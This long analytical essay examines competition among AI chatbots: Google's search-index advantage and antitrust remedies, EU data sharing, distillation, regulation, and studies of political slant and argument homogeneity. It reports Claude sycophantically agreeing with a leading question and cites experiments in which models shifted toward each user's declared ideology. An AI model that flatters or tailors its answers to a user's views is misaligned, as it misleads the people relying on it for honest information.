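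An AI system that grounds its answers in the whole web needs a search index, a huge and constantly updated record of web pages. Google estimated in 2020 that Apple would have to spend about $20 billion to replicate Google's search engine, and maintaining such an engine costs billions more each year.

Money alone may not be enough, because a search engine also improves through use. When people search for a phrase and click the fourth result instead of the first, the engine can rank that page higher. Google receives nine times as many searches a day as all its rivals combined, and nineteen times as many on mobile devices. Microsoft, which owns the search engine Bing, would need 17.5 years to collect the search and click data Google collects in 13 months. This gap in data matters most for unusual searches. In an analysis of 3.7 million different phrases typed into Google or Bing over a week,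 93 percent appeared only on Google and 4.8 percent only on Bing. Better results attract more users, whose searches further improve the results, and the advertising income pays for default positions on phones.

Stucke concludes that other developers will have to rely on Google for search results while competing with Gemini, Google's own AI system. Google could save its best results for Gemini, charge rivals more, limit how much they use or refuse to serve them. It has already declined OpenAI's request for a partnership to ground its answers in Google's search results. Google grounds Gemini with a fast internal search tool that it does not offer directly to outsiders, and it limits customers of its grounding service to one million queries a day.

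Mehta's findings support most of this argument, but they don't show that rivals must use Google. Developers can also buy results from Bing or from Brave, a smaller search company, and OpenAI began building its own index after quality problems with an outside supplier's results. Google's refusal did not stop OpenAI from leading the consumer market. However, a leading chatbot could still be worse at answering questions about recent news, such as yesterday's election, because people choose a chatbot for many reasons and may not notice this weakness.

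Stucke's test is weaker evidence than the court's figures. In October 2025 he asked three chatbots to review a blog post that mentioned the September 2025 assassination of the political activist Charlie Kirk. ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude treated the killing as an error, and only Gemini treated it as fact. Any serious search engine would have returned thousands of reports of the killing. The failures therefore suggest that the two systems didn't search or didn't use the results, and they are little evidence of whether Google's index is better than Bing's.

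Stucke also asked Claude whether its mistake confirmed his point, and he quotes its agreement that the episode showed the advantage of access to Google's index. But a model can't reliably explain why it made an error, and a leading question invites a sycophantic answer.

### What the court ordered

The Justice Department and several states sued Google in 2020. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, largely by paying phone makers, wireless carriers and browser developers for exclusive default positions. By the time he chose remedies a year later, chatbots had become the main new threat to Google. He wrote in the court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that the proceedings had become partly about keeping Google's dominance from spreading to AI, though he acknowledged that judges are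 not especially good at predicting the future.

Judge Mehta banned exclusive contracts for Google's search engine, browser and AI products, and limited default agreements to one year. But he let Google keep paying for default positions, because he thought banning the payments would badly hurt the companies that receive them. He also refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or to forbid it from favoring its own products. Part of his reasoning was that AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than almost any traditional search company had been in decades. Vaheesan, whose institute filed briefs supporting the government, objects that Mehta used the prospect of AI competition to justify letting Google continue the payments that had kept competitors out.

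The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) requires Google to help certain competitors build search engines. Google must give them a list of the web addresses in its index, with details such as when it last visited each page and how likely the page is to be spam. It must also share some of the user data it uses to train its ranking systems. The list is a single snapshot, so it would help a newcomer decide which pages to collect but would become outdated.

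Competitors can license Google's live search results for five years. They may use the license for at most 40 percent of their American queries in the first year, and the cap then falls to push them toward independence. The license covers queries from human users and excludes "synthetic" ones. Chatbots often rewrite a person's question as several searches, so the license's value for grounding will depend on how the court and its technical committee apply the word "synthetic." MediaPost's *Google AI Created Unknowns In Judge's Search Remedies* reports that a competitor must also show that it plans to invest in general search or search advertising. A small group that only wants better grounding for its chatbot may not qualify.

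Both sides appealed. In July 2026 the government asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly ruling but overturn the decision on payments, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states warned that Google could otherwise "buy tomorrow's defaults" with the proceeds of illegal conduct, Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports. Google wants the court to throw out the whole verdict, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The court had not ruled by early December, and the two sides had asked it to hear arguments as soon as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

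### Europe's approach

The EU has gone further on data. Its Digital Markets Act requires Google to share anonymized search data with other search engines. Google's first proposal removed 90 to 100 percent of unique queries and excluded AI chatbots from receiving the data, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. In July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to share much more and to include chatbots that offer search. Recipients can use the data for up to five years to improve their search technology, including the search a chatbot uses to ground its answers. They may not use it to train general-purpose AI models or simply copy Google's results.

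Recipients must wait at least a week for each day's data, so they cannot use it to see what people are clicking on during a breaking story. The rules also exclude the smallest newcomers, because a company needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and must either have offered search there for two years or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million.

*Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (European Commission, 2026) describes a companion order on distribution. From July 2027, people with Android phones will be able to summon a rival assistant by voice and let it act inside their apps, as Gemini can. Google is due to begin sharing search data in January 2027. It has appealed, arguing that the orders would expose people's private searches and weaken Android's security (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement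 To Share Search History Data*).

### The publishers' dilemma

Google also gets news articles on better terms than newcomers do. A newspaper can block OpenAI's crawler, the program that collects web pages, without losing readers who come from Google. That gives the newspaper some bargaining power, and OpenAI has signed licensing deals with publishers such as News Corp and the Associated Press. But a newspaper that blocks Google's search crawler disappears from the search engine that handles about 90 percent of searches.

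The court described a setting that lets publishers stop Google from using their articles to train its models or to ground answers in the Gemini app. The setting does not cover AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google puts above its search results. To stay out of those, a publisher has to block Google's crawler altogether.

The summaries can draw readers away from publishers. Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, says they have cut traffic to its websites by more than a third since 2024. Singh (2026), in *The Government Should Bring the Next Case Against Google for AI*, cites estimates that traffic from Google has fallen by about 25 to 50 percent for some publishers or kinds of search. Google replies that the summaries lead people to search more and discover new sites.

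Stucke notes that American newspapers' advertising revenue had already fallen from $49 billion in 2006 to $9.8 billion in 2022, two years before AI Overviews began. Further losses would make chatbots' answers less accurate, and competition among chatbots could not fix that. If a county's only newspaper closes, no chatbot will have a report of the county's budget meeting to base its answer on.

The government asked Mehta to require Google to let publishers keep their work out of individual AI products while staying in its search results. He acknowledged that publishers were "caught between a rock and a hard place," but refused because no publisher had testified and he saw no connection between the problem and the contracts that had made Google liable.

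Publishers then lost their own lawsuits. Stucke had hoped Penske might win, but Mehta dismissed its suit in September 2026, along with one by the education company Chegg. He had dismissed a similar suit by two newspaper publishers in March. Singh explains that Penske and Chegg claimed Google traded search traffic for content, but Mehta found no agreement because Google never promised anyone traffic. Mehta also regarded Search and AI Overviews as one product, so Google had not illegally forced publishers to accept one to get the other. Singh thinks the government could do better by treating Google as a dominant buyer of articles that uses its power in search to get them for AI without paying, though no court has yet accepted that theory.

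### Stucke's proposals

Stucke thinks antitrust lawsuits are too slow and uncertain to protect the marketplace of ideas. Regulators investigated Google for years before closing a first case in 2013, and the case filed in 2020 is still on appeal. He prefers rules that apply in advance, based on two bipartisan congressional bills from 2021 that did not become law.

The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have presumptively barred dominant platforms from favoring their own products or discriminating among the businesses that use them. Stucke argues Google then could not have given Gemini better search results than it gave competitors. The Ending Platform Monopolies Act would have gone further, and he thinks it could have stopped Google from owning both the leading search engine and an AI system that relies on it. He doubts Congress will act, so he urges states to pass similar laws.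 He would also restrict advertising targeted with personal data, because he thinks more competition for attention would otherwise reward false and divisive material.

A shorter version of Stucke's argument, INET's *AI, Antitrust, and the Future of the Marketplace of Ideas*, calls grounding a solvable problem if Google has to give rivals automatic access to its index on fair terms. This would make entry easier, but it could also make competing systems more alike, because more chatbots would rely on Google's choice of sources. Google usually supplies a model with only the first ten results, and Stucke worries that a source on the second page will vanish from every chatbot that relies on those results.

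Mehta's declining license handles this better, at least in principle, because it gives newcomers good search results while they build their own indexes, then takes the results away. But if building a competitive index remains too expensive, the newcomers will either fail or look for another large supplier.

### Is entry getting easier?

Many people think these worries are exaggerated. In *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*, Chilson (2025) told a congressional subcommittee that the AI industry showed "no signs of winner-take-all dynamics." He pointed to a chart of 2,011 companies working in data and AI, 578 of them added within about a year. He also cited the 11 developers who had matched OpenAI's GPT-4 by the end of 2024, and DeepSeek, whose powerful and unusually efficient model had surprised larger American companies.

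Chilson heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, which favors light regulation. Frazier is a senior fellow there, yet he wrote nine months later that the market was "far from" offering consumers a sufficiently diverse range of models. They are partly counting different things. Chilson's total includes companies that make chips, store data or sell AI tools to businesses, and a thousand of those may add nothing to what a person hears about immigration. His 11 developers are better evidence for the marketplace-of-ideas argument, because each had trained a model good enough to answer questions on such topics. By then, though, GPT-4 was more than a year old, and the leading developers had newer models.

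Falling prices help newcomers who don't need the best model. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop and much faster than the average.

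This is the cost of using a model, not of training a leading one. A charity that runs a chatbot for tenants can now afford answers that only a rich company could have bought two years ago. Cheaper computing does little to help a company match the newest models, since the leaders use it to train larger ones. Having an older model matters more for some questions than for others. A model from last year may explain the arguments over rent control perfectly well but give a noticeably worse answer to a difficult medical question.

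Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is another shortcut. A developer sends a leading model many questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This avoids much of the work of writing good examples, and the new model can pick up skills that cost the original developer far more to produce. It can also pick up the stronger model's mistakes and its way of handling disputed questions, so the new competitor adds little independent judgment to the market.

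OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing systems. On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale," as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), one American official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique.

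The dispute affects people outside China because many newcomers adapt Chinese open-weight models. If the official's view is right and American companies and officials stopped the copying, the free models would fall further behind, and newcomers who adapt them would find it harder to compete. The case for stopping the copying is partly commercial, since a company that spends billions on a model will be reluctant to do so again if rivals can copy it cheaply. The case also rests on safety, because a copy may acquire a model's dangerous skills without the safeguards its developer added.

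### Rules as barriers

Chilson told Congress that regulation was the main threat to AI competition. He relied on the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that established companies often use political influence to obtain rules that keep rivals out. Even well-meant rules can have that effect, because a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and audits over millions of customers. State legislators had introduced more than 900 AI bills in the first months of 2025, and a startup might have to comply with many conflicting laws. Chilson asked Congress to override restrictive state laws and to limit developers' liability when other people misuse their models. He also opposed restrictions on open-weight models, which he regards as an important way for small companies to compete.

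This is a sound warning about badly designed rules, but Chilson does not measure how much any AI law has reduced entry. Legislators can also exempt small companies. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of advanced models, applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A newcomer that adapts an open-weight model for a few hundred dollars is far below that threshold.

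Federal controls became more direct in June 2026. An executive order called for developers to voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

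*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, describes the result as licensing in practice. The administration can reply that the order makes participation voluntary, but this is less convincing once the government has shown it can take a model off the market. In some ways an unofficial license is worse for newcomers than an official one, which would normally come with published standards and a way to appeal. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing arrangement.

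Anthropic could survive a 19-day withdrawal, but a startup with one model and a few months of cash might not, and its investors would know that in advance. The owner of a product that depended on a withdrawn model also had to find a substitute, despite having done nothing to concern the government.

There are serious reasons to check models before release. A powerful model may help someone break into a hospital's computers or make a weapon, and a developer that has published a model's parameters cannot take them back. Frazier, who wants more competition, concedes that having many labs at the frontier may raise the chance that one loses control of a system or lets criminals steal it. He still prefers that risk to dependence on a few companies, which he thinks would lead to stagnation.

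Holmes's exception for imminent dangers leaves room for testing whether a model can write a cyberattack, because rival chatbots can't counter an attack with better arguments. The exception doesn't support testing whether the model gives a fair account of the president's tariffs. But a licensing system that begins by testing for dangerous capabilities gives officials an opportunity to judge political content too.

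### Do newcomers bring new viewpoints?

xAI is the clearest example of a company that entered the market to offer a different outlook. In April 2023, Elon Musk said on Fox News that OpenAI was training its AI to be politically correct and that he would start a "maximum truth-seeking" alternative. xAI released its chatbot, Grok, that November, and later built the Colossus 2 data center. A critic of the existing systems was therefore able to enter the market and reach the largest scale within a few years. But Musk was among the richest people in the world and already owned X, the social network that gave Grok its first users. His success is little evidence that a dissenter without those advantages could do the same.

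Other developers have entered the market with aims that have less to do with politics. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 to put more emphasis on safety. In 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, an open-weight model trained on text in more than 1,000 languages, with documentation that lets outsiders inspect how they made it. Apertus is not a leading model, but its developers chose its pretraining text themselves. As a result, it may give better answers to speakers of Romansh, whom most companies have little commercial reason to serve. Neither project set out to offer a particular view of abortion or taxes. A market can therefore gain developers who disagree about how to build AI without much change in the answers voters get to political questions.

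People with unusual political or religious views will more often adapt or build on an existing model than train their own, since few of them have billions of dollars. This can do a lot to balance the views that AI systems offer. Mill wanted people to hear an opinion from those who actually believe it, and a group of Quakers can now produce a chatbot that makes the case for pacifism as well as they know how. Many other groups could do the same for their own causes at modest cost, although each would still have to find an audience.

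Low entry costs do less to improve accuracy. Suppose all hundred groups adapt the same Chinese open-weight model, and that model learned in pretraining to misstate the result of a famous study on gun laws. The gun-control chatbot and the gun-rights chatbot will interpret the study differently, but both will give the same wrong number unless one of the groups checks the original study and corrects its system.

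## How much competing AI systems differ in what they say

The hundred groups in that example share an error because they share a model. Models trained by different companies can also share errors if they learn from the same text or if the companies copy one another. Researchers have measured the political slant of rival systems and counted how many different arguments the systems produce. Both kinds of study find real differences, but smaller ones than the companies' marketing suggests.

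### Measuring political slant

The simplest way to compare chatbots' political leanings is to give them a political quiz designed for people. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a test of this kind on seven chatbots. But few people ask a chatbot to fill in a quiz, and its score may be a poor guide to how it answers ordinary questions.

In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer tested AI models in a way closer to normal use. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans judge the slant of the answers (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). On 18 of the questions, people thought nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a slant in those of seven.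 OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted, four times as much as Google's. Elon Musk's xAI, which advertises unbiased answers, came second. Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

For example, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote that ending the death penalty "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable," without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. The raters called this answer left-leaning. They were objecting to its lack of balance, since it makes hardly any factual claims that could be wrong.

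*The Washington Post* reused the questions in June 2026, but a reporter, not a panel of the public, read the answers. The newspaper limited each model to 30 words and recorded whether the answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the left-only shares for the rest: 70 percent for DeepSeek, 50 for Arya (a chatbot from the right-wing social network Gab), 43 for Anthropic's Claude, 40 for Musk's Grok and 7 for Google's Gemini. Gemini gave both sides in all its other answers.

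The answer a person gets depends on which system they ask. On *Citizens United*, the 2010 ruling that loosened limits on corporate election spending, OpenAI's model said the decision should be overturned, while Google's and Anthropic's presented both sides. But the six models range from left-leaning to two-sided, and none is mainly conservative. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave left-only answers more often than right-leaning ones. Gab says it built Arya with "Christian values and conservative principles," yet Arya offered a left-leaning argument 12 times as often as a right-leaning one. The American newspapers in Gentzkow and Shapiro's study matched their readers' politics much more closely than these models match their users'.

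OpenAI said it could not replicate the *Post*'s results, and Google could not reproduce the few one-sided answers from Gemini. The *Post* had asked each question five times and found the pattern fairly stable. Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more than 30 words to add context. That is a fair point about Claude, but the word limit can't fully explain the results, because Gemini fitted both sides into 30 words almost every time.

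Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, measured slant by asking whether people on each side of an issue approve of the same answer. They recruited 7,434 Americans, recorded where each stood on issues such as abortion and gun control, and had them rate answers without knowing which model wrote them. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT's ordinary answers averaged 0.72 from the more liberal side of each issue and 0.60 from the more conservative side. Claude, Gemini and Meta's Llama also scored higher with the more liberal side. Grok's averages were almost even, at 0.61 and 0.60.

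Conservatives liked Grok's answers no better than GPT's, and they liked Claude's slightly more than either. Grok's scores were even between liberals and conservatives because liberals liked its answers less than those of the other chatbots. Musk set out to offer an alternative for people who distrusted the existing chatbots, but on this measure, those people did not prefer Grok's answers.

Where Grok differs from other systems, its owner may be the reason. The Decoder notes that in the *Post*'s test Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on transgender rights, which matches Musk's public statements, and infers that someone intervened deliberately. One topic is weak evidence, but the case fits the worry that chatbot owners have more freedom than newspaper owners had. Hall writes in *AI's Political Architecture* that models with competing outlooks could become a healthy information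 ecosystem or one that billionaires control. Counting viewpoints might not be enough to distinguish the two.

### What the slant tests miss

Rankings of AI systems by slant vary from study to study. The public saw DeepSeek as neutral in 2025, but it ranked as the second most one-sided system in 2026. Grok was the second most slanted in one study and nearly even in another. The companies released new models between the studies, and the studies measured different things, so the results don't show how much of the change came from the models.

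Part of the difficulty is that researchers tend to write neutral questions, while people often don't. Stray and colleagues took their prompts from Reddit, including some from users who were plainly angry, and found that answers to charged questions earned lower approval than answers to calm ones. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that a model's political neutrality also shifts with the language of the prompt, so a test in English is a poor guide to what people read in other languages. The study uses paired requests, one for each side of a topic, and another model judges whether the two responses are equally helpful and whether one hedges more than the other.

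Chatbots may also adjust their answers to the person asking. The *Post* turned personalization off, which made its comparison cleaner but less realistic. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reviews earlier experiments on such adjustment, including one on Brazilian politics in which a large set of models moved toward whichever ideology the user had declared. If that is common, a model's average slant on neutral questions reveals little about what it tells a committed socialist or conservative, and two systems with very different averages could give the same person much the same answer.

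Every test also has to choose a neutral point. A quiz uses the middle of its own scale. Westwood's team used the perceptions of American raters, and Stray and colleagues used equal approval from both sides. These standards can conflict. Most Americans have supported the death penalty for decades, while most European countries have abolished it, so an answer that seems centrist in Texas may seem extreme in Norway. Even within the United States, a single left-right scale fits some subjects badly. In Stray and colleagues' data, opinions on labor unions and the death penalty had little to do with the main liberal-conservative divide.

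Counting sides also rewards a system for presenting a side that may not deserve inclusion. When the *Post* asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, only Gemini offered an argument in favor. That answer was balanced only if conquest is a serious position, which the test can't determine. The Decoder adds that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with the scientific consensus, so a model that gave them equal weight would sacrifice accuracy for balance. Hall concedes a version of this point, telling Harrison that what users perceive as neutral may not be correct and that a studiously neutral tone can favor the status quo.

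### Do rival systems make the same arguments?

Two AI systems can favor the same side of an issue but give different arguments for it. They can also both present opposing sides but rely on the same few arguments. For a person who consults several systems, the variety of the arguments matters at least as much as which side they support.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models give strikingly similar responses even to open-ended requests with no correct answer. In its best-known example, responses to "Write a metaphor involving time" supposedly fell into just two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the work in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found that the responses did not fall into two clusters by any method they tried. They also objected that the original study compared the similarity of answers to one prompt with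 the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts. Two metaphors about time will naturally resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe. Some excess similarity remained after they allowed for this, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

A better baseline is what people write when they answer the same question. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) used 195 debates from *The New York Times*, each made up of short essays by several invited contributors on one question. They gave the same questions to GPT, Claude, Gemini and two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Minimax. They then used another model to extract each essay's main argument and judge which arguments substantially overlapped. They counted an argument as unique if no other essay in its group made it.

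Among the human writers, 65.3 percent of main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 percent among the models. In one debate, on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued that people should keep up essential hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human contributors made that argument. The others wrote about topics such as hand washing, advertising and the religious meaning of purification.

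The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated. Kim and colleagues sampled each model several times but kept only one representative argument, which removes variation within a model, and newspaper editors presumably choose debate contributors who will disagree. But the pattern held in longer essays from *Boston Review*, where 78.6 percent of human arguments and 18.4 percent of the models' were unique. It also held in recent forums, some published after the models' training data ended, which makes it unlikely that the models were just reciting old debates.

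Even when essays defended the same main argument, the models supported it in fewer ways than people did. Of the models' supporting points, 9.1 percent were unique, compared with 41.0 percent of people's. A human writer on flood protection might discuss Hurricane Sandy, whereas the models more often appealed to unnamed research or a general principle.

Kim and colleagues did not measure the quality of the models' arguments, so these results don't show that the arguments were bad. About three-quarters of them matched something a human contributor had written. In a marketplace of ideas, though, five AI systems that offer the same argument provide much less competition than their number suggests.

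### Does mixing models restore the variety?

Kim and colleagues also told each model to write a set of essays that differed as much as possible. Uniqueness rose sharply, to 45 percent for GPT and 82 percent for Gemini. But a typical model still produced only about half of the distinct arguments people had made. Together, the five models produced 73.9 percent of them.

The missing quarter consisted mostly of arguments that only one person had made. The pool recovered 67.8 percent of these, compared with 98.1 percent of the arguments that several people had made. Mill, who defended unpopular opinions, would have cared most about the arguments made by only one person. A reader who asks each of five chatbots for a variety of arguments will hear nearly all the common ones and miss about a third of the unusual ones.

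*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from a very different task. It compares students' ideas for new products costing less than $50 with ideas from language models. Its diversity score is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of ideas, so a set of near-duplicates scores close to 0. The human ideas scored 0.773. No single model matched that, and OpenAI's o3-mini scored only 0.495, partly because it repeatedly generated ideas for desk organizers. A pool drawn equally from four companies' models scored 0.763, which was not significantly different from the human score.

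This gives competition limited support, because the pool was only a little more varied than its most varied member, GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 0.756. The four models averaged about 0.736 on their own, so mixing companies helped mainly by protecting the user against choosing a less varied model. The researchers could get almost as much variety from one company. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.679 to 0.757 when they asked it to write for randomly generated personas, such as a nursing student who works nights.

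The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Terwiesch and colleagues measured how spread out a set of ideas is, while Kim and colleagues measured how much of the human range the models cover. A set can be spread out and still miss parts of that range. Terwiesch and colleagues checked for this with up to 1,000 ideas from GPT-4o. As they added ideas, the model's output came steadily closer to the human ideas on average, but some human ideas remained far from anything it produced. Their models also date from 2023 to early 2025, and their task, inventing gadgets for students, is quite different from arguing about immigration.

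### Why separate systems resemble each other

The most basic reason competing AI systems say similar things is that their pretraining text overlaps. Every developer wants as much good writing as it can get, and they all draw on the same internet. Suppose 900 web pages repeat a wrong figure from a famous study and 100 give the right one. Two developers that collect these pages independently will both train models that assign the wrong figure a higher probability, though neither chose that result. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* that the training objective makes this worse, because a model that predicts likely continuations underrepresents rare ones. A developer can reweight its data or add sources that others lack, as the Swiss developers of Apertus did with text in more than 1,000 languages, but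 any two large models will still share much of their training text.

Post-training can push models further in the same direction. Developers often use a reward model, a program trained on people's ratings, to score a model's answers and train it to produce higher-scoring ones. Kim and colleagues tested two publicly available reward models on human essays from the *Times* debates. One scored essays with common arguments above essays with unique ones in 75 percent of debates, and the other did so in 67 percent. When a person and a language model had made the same argument, both reward models scored the language model's essay higher in every debate. Training on such scores would teach a model to say what most others say. The leading companies use their own private ratings, so these results suggest a plausible mechanism but don't show what happened in any particular chatbot. However, Sourati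 and colleagues cite research that found less variety in models after training on human ratings.

Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, passes on the stronger model's mistakes and habits along with its skills. The Decoder suggests that Grok may lean left because xAI trained it on the same data as its rivals or even on their outputs. The Decoder offers no direct evidence for this, and shared pretraining text could produce the same lean. Outsiders usually can't tell which explanation is right, because developers rarely publish their training data.

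Even models with nothing in common would give similar answers if they looked them up in the same place. States United's *AI and Elections* tested how ChatGPT and Google's AI handled voters' questions and found that 12.3 percent of the 3,481 links in the responses went to Wikipedia. ChatGPT mentioned a state election website in only 39.4 percent of its responses.

In the autumn of 2026, several chatbots came to depend on the Ballot Brief, a website that one man ran with the help of AI, whereas Wikipedia has thousands of editors. Ben Torres Ezrick, a former technology executive, had sent AI agents across the web to compile profiles of thousands of candidates, and he wanted chatbots to use his site. Duncan and Schaul (2026) report in *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* that *The Washington Post* asked six companies' chatbots for a voter guide to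 an address in each of the country's 3,100 counties. ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief in 22 percent of its answers, and Microsoft's Copilot in 75 percent.

The site contained many mistakes. It merged two California candidates named Robert Garcia into one person and listed several members of Congress on the wrong committees. It also credited Senator Jon Husted of Ohio with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated this error to the *Post*. A voter who checked Copilot against ChatGPT might have thought two large, rival companies had confirmed a claim when both were relying on a site that hardly anyone had checked. The *Post* reports only Copilot making the Husted error, so it did not document this kind of false confirmation, but the case shows how it could happen.

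Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, worries that Ezrick, who used to work for the video site Rumble, could tilt the answers politically. The errors the *Post* lists look careless rather than partisan. But someone who wanted to slant the answers of several chatbots at once might need only one well-organized website. Two other small AI-built sites also appeared regularly in the answers.

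Competition among chatbots did not correct the problem. After the *Post* told OpenAI what it had found, ChatGPT's use of the Ballot Brief fell to 4 percent in a second round of tests. In the same round, Anthropic's Claude, which had earlier relied on established nonprofit voter guides, began linking to the site frequently. Ballotpedia, an election reference site with about 90 staff, had been accidentally blocking ChatGPT because of faulty security settings.

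A site like this can also lead models to treat AI errors as evidence. Mowafak Allaham, a doctoral student at Northwestern University, found that 16 percent of the sources chatbots cited on politics, health and the environment were AI-made, according to Duncan and Schaul. If a model gets a candidate's record wrong while writing such a page, another model may find the page in a search and use it as a source.

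### When agreement is evidence

Similar answers are sometimes desirable. Every chatbot should give the same figure for the speed of light, and if competition brought them all to the right one, it has done what its supporters hoped. But users can't tell from agreement alone whether the answer is correct or a shared mistake.

Suppose three systems each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80 percent of the time, and a user goes with the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

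0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.

If three AI systems are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a user who follows the majority answer is right 89.6 percent of the time. If the three always err together, the majority is right 80 percent of the time, which is no better than consulting one system.

The difference in accuracy is even larger for unanimous answers. If the three systems' errors are independent, all three agree on 52 percent of questions and are right on 98.5 percent of those. If they share all their errors, they agree on every question and are right on 80 percent.

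Real systems probably fall between these extremes. In one hypothetical case, three systems all give the same wrong answer to one question in ten, perhaps because the web is full of it. They err independently on the other questions, and each is right 80 percent of the time overall. The majority is then right about 87 percent of the time, so most of the benefit of asking three systems remains. But unanimous answers are right only about 86 percent of the time, compared with about 89 percent for two-to-one verdicts, because the systems never split on the questions where they share the same error.

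When three systems agree, a user can't tell from the agreement alone whether the question is easy or one that misleads all three. Researchers can test systems on questions with known answers and check whether they tend to be wrong together, as the top AI judges in the *SLMJury* tests mostly were. An ordinary user learns more by checking the sources behind the answers. If one chatbot cites a county's official results and another cites a local newspaper's report, their agreement provides some independent confirmation, which it wouldn't if both cited the same source, such as the Ballot Brief.

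Questions of value, such as whether the state should execute murderers, have no established correct answer. If every system leans the same way on such a question, balance is lost, and adding similar systems will not restore it.

### Do chatbots draw people toward the middle?

Some writers think it is good that chatbots resemble each other. In 2026, John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times*, who published a simulation in March, and the philosopher Dan Williams both argued that AI may draw people toward moderate and expert views. In November, Kotran (2026) credited both and developed the argument in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*

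Kotran begins by noting that half of American adults have used a chatbot and a quarter use one every day. Many of them would otherwise learn about the world from social media feeds, which reward posts that provoke a reaction, whether or not they are true. A chatbot answers the question a person asks, and its developer has a commercial reason to make the answer accurate, because the most important customers are businesses. Lawyers, bankers and consultants will not keep paying for a system that invents facts. People who ask the same system about politics benefit from the standards these professionals demand.

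In this version of the marketplace-of-ideas argument, most users do not have to be careful judges, because a minority of demanding buyers raises the quality for everyone. The systems would also be alike, since accurate sources tend to report the same facts. In Kotran's best example, he asked Claude which cold remedy suits someone who takes drugs for diabetes and high blood pressure. Answering that question would otherwise mean checking every ingredient in several products against two conditions and three prescriptions. An emergency physician thought Claude's answer was reasonable.

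It is less clear that these incentives extend to politics. A law firm will notice if a chatbot invents a court case, but it has no reason to notice if the chatbot omits the best argument for a border wall. In the *Post*'s test, OpenAI's model endorsed abolishing the Electoral College and adopting single-payer health care, neither of which is a centrist position in American politics. Kotran can reply that he is comparing chatbots with social media, not with an ideal, and that a chatbot can lean left and still be calmer than a feed full of outrage. Kim and colleagues' results support him on tone, since 63.4 percent of the models' essays on two-sided questions took a strong stance, compared with 76.1 percent of the human ones.

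Moderate opinion and expert opinion can also differ. Economists are generally much more favorable to free trade than voters are, so a chatbot that follows the experts will move some people away from the political center. Sourati and colleagues further object that models converge on the norms of English-speaking, wealthy and socially advantaged people, rather than on a neutral center, because those people wrote much of the training text. People outside that group may feel that the models are pulling them toward someone else's opinions rather than toward the middle.

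The moderating effect also requires the system to keep its position when a user challenges it. If models shift toward each user's declared ideology, as they did in the Brazilian experiment, they could reinforce the divisions they are supposed to reduce. *Framing the Narrative* notes the concern that models may act as personalized echo chambers.

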